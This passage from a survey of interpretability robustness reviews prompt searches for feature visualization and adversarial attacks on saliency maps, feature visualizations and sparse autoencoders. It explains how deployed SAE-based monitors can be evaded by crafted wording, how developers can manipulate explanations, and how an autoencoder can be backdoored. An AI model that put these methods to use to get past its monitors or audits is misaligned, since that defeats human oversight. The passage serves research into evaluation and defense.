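Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins argued in *ADAPT* (February 2026) that existing methods were poorly suited to feature visualization because they often got stuck. Their method first builds prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeping those that activate the feature most. It then improves the prompts by trying token replacements, some proposed using gradients and others using the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that small variations on one early success don't displace the rest.

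On 486 sparse-autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of features and than EPO for 78.6%. GCG beat EPO for 63.2%, whereas EPO did better in ContextBench. Differences in the tests probably explain the reversal. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when they scored the prompts, and they took GCG's best result from six independent searches, while EPO split its search across different levels of fluency.

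They also tested how well the gradient predicted which token replacements would increase the activation. Among the replacements GCG tried, those ranked highest by the gradient were only slightly more likely to increase it, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the large increases. The gradient also ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

To see whether fluency helps the search, the researchers added a penalty for disfluent text to GCG, at four strengths, and ran it on 50 features, most of them difficult. Stronger penalties led to lower activations. This doesn't show that ADAPT's penalty is harmful, because ADAPT applies it mainly in later rounds, after the search has found promising prompts.

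Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, then judged prompts for 60 features on a five-point scale. A moderate fluency penalty did not significantly change the ratings of GCG's prompts, while ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings. For GCG without a penalty, activation and rating correlated at 0.645. However, the raters saw an explanation of each feature and the dataset text that activates it before judging the prompts. The study therefore measured whether people could recognize a known meaning in a prompt, which is easier than working out an unknown meaning from the prompt alone.

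### Does an unnatural prompt reveal what a feature means?

Strange prompts can be informative because they contain combinations that people rarely write. Ordinary text seldom includes "i.e. for example", so it would give little indication that the neuron in Pythia responds more strongly to both cues together. But a search can also raise a feature's activation through interference from other features, without including what the feature normally represents. The resulting nonsense would be good evidence of superposition but would reveal little about the feature's meaning.

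The ADAPT study suggests that this is uncommon at the highest activations, since GCG prompts that activated a feature more than any dataset passage were mostly easy to interpret. But a neuron's strongest response may not be typical. "Introduces an example" is an accurate description of the Pythia neuron when its activation is above 5, but a poor one below that. Requiring fluent text doesn't fix this. Passages with moderate activation are a better guide to what a neuron does most of the time.

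An interpretation is also easier to trust if it predicts how the neuron responds to new sentences. For the Pythia neuron, one could test ordinary sentences containing "for instance", which means the same as "for example" but lacks the word "example". A strong response would suggest that the neuron represents the idea of giving an example, while a weak one would suggest that it depends on particular words and spellings. This is the text equivalent of a copy/paste test, because the new sentences don't come from the search.

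### Perturbing activations directly

A tester who wants to expose a hidden behavior, but doesn't need to find the words that cause it, can perturb the model's internal activations instead of its text. Activations are continuous, so small gradient steps work again, and the tester doesn't need to guess a whole password before seeing any effect. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) uses such perturbations during training as a defense. Its text classification experiments included eight trojans, planted as specific mislabelled examples. Perturbing activations requires full access to the model and may produce activations that no real text could cause, so a failure under this test is a reason to look for a prompt, not proof that one exists. The paper also warns that a model's resistance to these perturbations could create a false sense of security.

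## Can attacks show whether an explanation is reliable?

The previous section described searches for text that activates a chosen feature. The same kind of search can test an explanation by looking for a small change to the input that changes the explanation but not the model's answer. If an invisible change moves the bright part of a saliency map from a dog to the sky while the model still answers "dog", that gives us reason to doubt how well the first map explained the answer.

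### Holding the prediction fixed

An ordinary attack raises the loss until the prediction changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the prediction and attacked the explanation:

$$\max_{\delta}\;D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x).$$

Here $I(x)$ is the explanation for image $x$, $D$ measures how much two explanations differ, and $f(x)$ is the predicted label. The search works much like PGD. It takes 300 small steps inside the budget and, among the results that keep the same label, picks the one whose explanation differs most from the original.

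The attacks used several versions of $D$. One lowers the importance of the pixels that mattered most, another moves the map's center as far as possible, and a third concentrates importance in a region the attacker picks. With a budget of 8/255, the third version moved the focus of a map from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

On 512 ImageNet photographs, the first two attacks changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size did. But even when random noise shifted every pixel by 8/255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average. (Two unrelated sets of that size would share about 2%.) The noise changed the overall shape of the maps much less than the exact ranking of pixels. Of the three saliency methods tested, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path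 from a reference image to the real one, was the hardest to attack.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which estimate which training examples most affected a prediction. For a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, a one-step attack with the same perturbation limit left an average of only two of the original five most influential training images in the top five.

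### Why a map can change when the answer doesn't

A small change to an input can reverse a gradient map without changing the network's score. In a hypothetical network with two input pixels, the score is the larger of the two pixel values. At $(0.50, 0.49)$, the score is 0.50 and depends only on the first pixel, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Changing each pixel by 0.01, to $(0.49, 0.50)$, leaves the score at 0.50 but changes the gradient to $(0, 1)$.

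Deep ReLU networks have many such kinks. More generally, a small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the score curves. A linear model has no curvature, so no attack can change its gradient map. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the problem gets worse with more pixels, and illustrate this with a score of the form $g(w^\top x)$. That example doesn't quite fit their experiments, because its gradient is always a multiple of $w$. An attack can therefore only make the whole map brighter or darker, and they had rescaled their maps to remove that difference.

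Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. For a target map $h^t$, they minimized

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the explanation and $g$ the network's output. In one example, the explanation for a photograph of a dog became the explanation for a cat. In another, the map displayed a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated it.

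They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. They set no fixed limit on how much an image could change, so the result is hard to compare with an attack limited to 8/255, but they describe the changes as hardly perceptible.

Their theorem bounds how far the map can move between two inputs $p$ and $q$ that give the same output:

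$$\|h(p)-h(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)\le\beta C\,d(p,q).$$

In this formula, $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal output, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of that surface, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights. The network uses softplus, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, a rounded version of ReLU whose corner gets sharper as $\beta$ grows.

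The bound suggests computing the explanation from a copy of the network with a small $\beta$ as a remedy, while leaving the network that makes the predictions unchanged. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, this recovered the original maps, and the smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly.

The drawback of smoothing is that the map becomes more stable partly because it describes a different network. If we write the two-pixel network's score as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and round the corner with $\beta=1$, the gradient is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$ at both points, so the attack barely changes the map. But at $(1, 0)$, where the real network depends only on the first pixel, the smoothed map still gives 27% of the importance to the second.

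### Changing the network instead of the input

Someone who controls the model can manipulate an explanation without changing the input. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that feature visualizations showed something unrelated to what the units normally do.

Their first method exploits the fact that feature visualization starts from noise and never looks much like a photograph. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. They trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for a natural image and 0 for a visualization, and wired the units together along these lines:

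$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),$$

with a very large constant $k$. On a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ behaves like the feather unit. During feature visualization the second term is zero, and the search produces a donut. Geirhos and colleagues repeated this for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and could shuffle the visualizations or replace them with the Mona Lisa. Accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because $E$ was right 99.49% of the time.

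The second method needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then looked nearly the same, and accuracy didn't change.

Gradient maps have a similar weakness. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that fixing a function's values only on the data manifold leaves its derivatives at right angles to the manifold unconstrained. A developer can therefore, in principle, change a model's gradient maps without changing its predictions on realistic images.

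These demonstrations show what a dishonest developer could do. To see whether ordinary networks have the same problem, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether a visualization of a class activates the same units as photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In an unaltered Inception-V1, visualizations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

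They conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The warning is fair, but they tested only one visualization method on the last-layer units of one standard network. The test would be worth repeating on robust models, whose visualizations need no added constraints.

Feature visualization finds an input where a unit's activation peaks, but knowing a function's peak helps little in predicting its other values. Geirhos and colleagues show theoretically that, for an arbitrary neural network, no method of predicting a unit's activation from its visualizations can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the middle of the range. If activations run from 0 to 1, for example, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5. This result doesn't show that visualizations usually mislead, and Geirhos and colleagues still recommend them for exploration,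 though not for confirming a hypothesis.

### Attacking sparse autoencoders with one token

People now interpret language models largely through sparse autoencoders. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (May 2025), Li, Srinivas and colleagues tested these the same way, by attacking autoencoders for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3 8B. The attacker could replace a single token of the text or add one at the end.

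The search adapts GCG. An autoencoder's list of active features changes in jumps, so it gives no useful gradient. The researchers therefore took gradients of a smoother quantity, such as the cosine similarity between two texts' feature values before the autoencoder sets most of them to zero. They used these to shortlist 300 tokens for the position under attack, then tested candidates on the autoencoder itself. For attacks on the whole list of active features, the measure was the overlap between the $k$ strongest features of two texts:

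$$\frac{|\mathcal I_k(z)\cap\mathcal I_k(z')|}{k}.$$

Such an attack could aim to move the features away from the original in any direction, or toward those of an unrelated text. Other attacks tried to switch one chosen feature on or off, comparing candidates by that feature's rank among all the features. Successful attacks included these types.

| Original text | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
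| "Write a tutorial on how to commit insider trading and avoid getting caught" | "commit" → "Ethereum" | Overlap with a question about analog watches rose from 28.7% to 57.9% |
| "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" | "Depot" → "UITableView" | Overlap with the original text's features fell to 23.8% |
| "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" | "bounce" → "estate" | One feature rose from 9,715th strongest to 9th |
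| "Colgate to cut workforce" | "to" → "mycelium" | One feature fell from 4th strongest to 1,247th |

Across the tests, undirected attacks cut the overlap with the original to roughly 20% to 30%, and directed attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Attacks could manipulate more than 60% of the individual features they targeted, and about 90% when the aim was to switch features off. They consistently failed only when trying to switch on the features least active for a text, probably because many of those features never respond to anything. These figures are averages over every position in the text, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better.

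### Did the language model change too?

Unlike the image attacks, the search did not require the model's output to stay the same, so Li and colleagues checked for changes afterwards. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The researchers also read the models' short summaries of the texts, which sometimes differed but rarely mentioned the inserted word.

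That is decent evidence that the general topic survived, but not that the model would have answered the request in the same way. A signal of whether a request is harmful can survive a large change in everything else. The abstract of an earlier version, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, said that the attacks barely affected the models' outputs. The revised abstract makes the more careful claim that they barely affected the models' activations.

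A changed word is also visible, which complicates the result. "UITableView" is the name of a programming component, and a good concept detector *should* react when it appears in a business headline. Li and colleagues assume that texts one token apart mean nearly the same thing, which is doubtful when the text has five tokens. Still, one odd word hardly justifies replacing three quarters of the active features.

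The most useful control replaced a word with a synonym chosen by another language model, without any search. The overlap with the original features was then 66% to 73%, so about three features in ten changed after a harmless edit. None of the individual features being tracked switched on or off. The full list of active features is therefore unstable even without an attack. The strongest features seem to hold up under ordinary rewording and fail mainly under a deliberate search.

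### Proposed remedies

In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (April 2026), Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues proposed randomly replacing tokens while the autoencoder trains, so that it can't rely on words that merely tend to occur together. They report gains on unfamiliar data and fewer cases where a specific feature activates in place of a general one. These results don't show whether the features also resist a search like Li and colleagues'.

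Training is another source of instability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that separate training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries from the same model, and offers a modified design that makes the dictionaries more consistent. This would help researchers compare results, but a consistent dictionary could still be easy to attack.

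Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) cite the 2025 attacks in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, but they examine whether routing a model's activations through an autoencoder makes the model harder to jailbreak. It did in their tests, but this doesn't show whether the feature readings were right.

### What a successful attack proves

Ghorbani and colleagues were careful from the start not to claim that their attack makes gradient maps wrong. A gradient map describes how the network responds near one input. The attack changes the input, and the new map correctly describes the response near the new one. In the two-pixel example, both maps are exactly right. The attack does show that a map can't be relied on as a lasting reason ("it's a dog because of the ears") that also holds for a nearly identical picture.

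A successful attack doesn't show that the explanation of the unmodified input was wrong, just as an adversarial example doesn't show that the classifier was wrong about the original photograph. A failed attack proves even less about reliability, because an edge detector would pass most tests of this kind even though it ignores the network.

The random-noise and synonym results therefore matter more than the attacks for a researcher who studies their own model on an ordinary dataset. They suggest trusting the rough location of a bright region over the ranking of its pixels, and a few strong features over the whole list. A fragile explanation may waste some time but needn't lead to a false conclusion if the researcher uses it to form a hypothesis and then tests that hypothesis on new inputs, as in a copy/paste test. Debugging requires a more reliable explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is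 a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an autoencoder that links gender and profession, where the link is useful for correcting a bias only if it also holds in other contexts.

When a filter monitors a deployed language model, the people it is meant to catch write the inputs. If it flags harmful requests by their autoencoder features, it has to work on any wording a user can find to evade it. The user may not need access to the model, since Li and colleagues' attacks kept some of their effect on other models. The 2025 results are a strong reason not to rely on the features alone for monitoring.

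Audits are harder still if the company under review supplies the network. Geirhos and colleagues advise against using feature visualization in such audits. Adding the photographs that activate a unit most may not help, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate those too. The auditor also has to trust the tool. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the half of an autoencoder that turns features back into activations. This plants a behavior of the attacker's choice but leaves every feature reading the same.

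Selection can also mislead when nobody intends it to. The prompt searches in the previous section can raise a feature's activation through interference alone, so explanations based on their results deserve some of the same suspicion.
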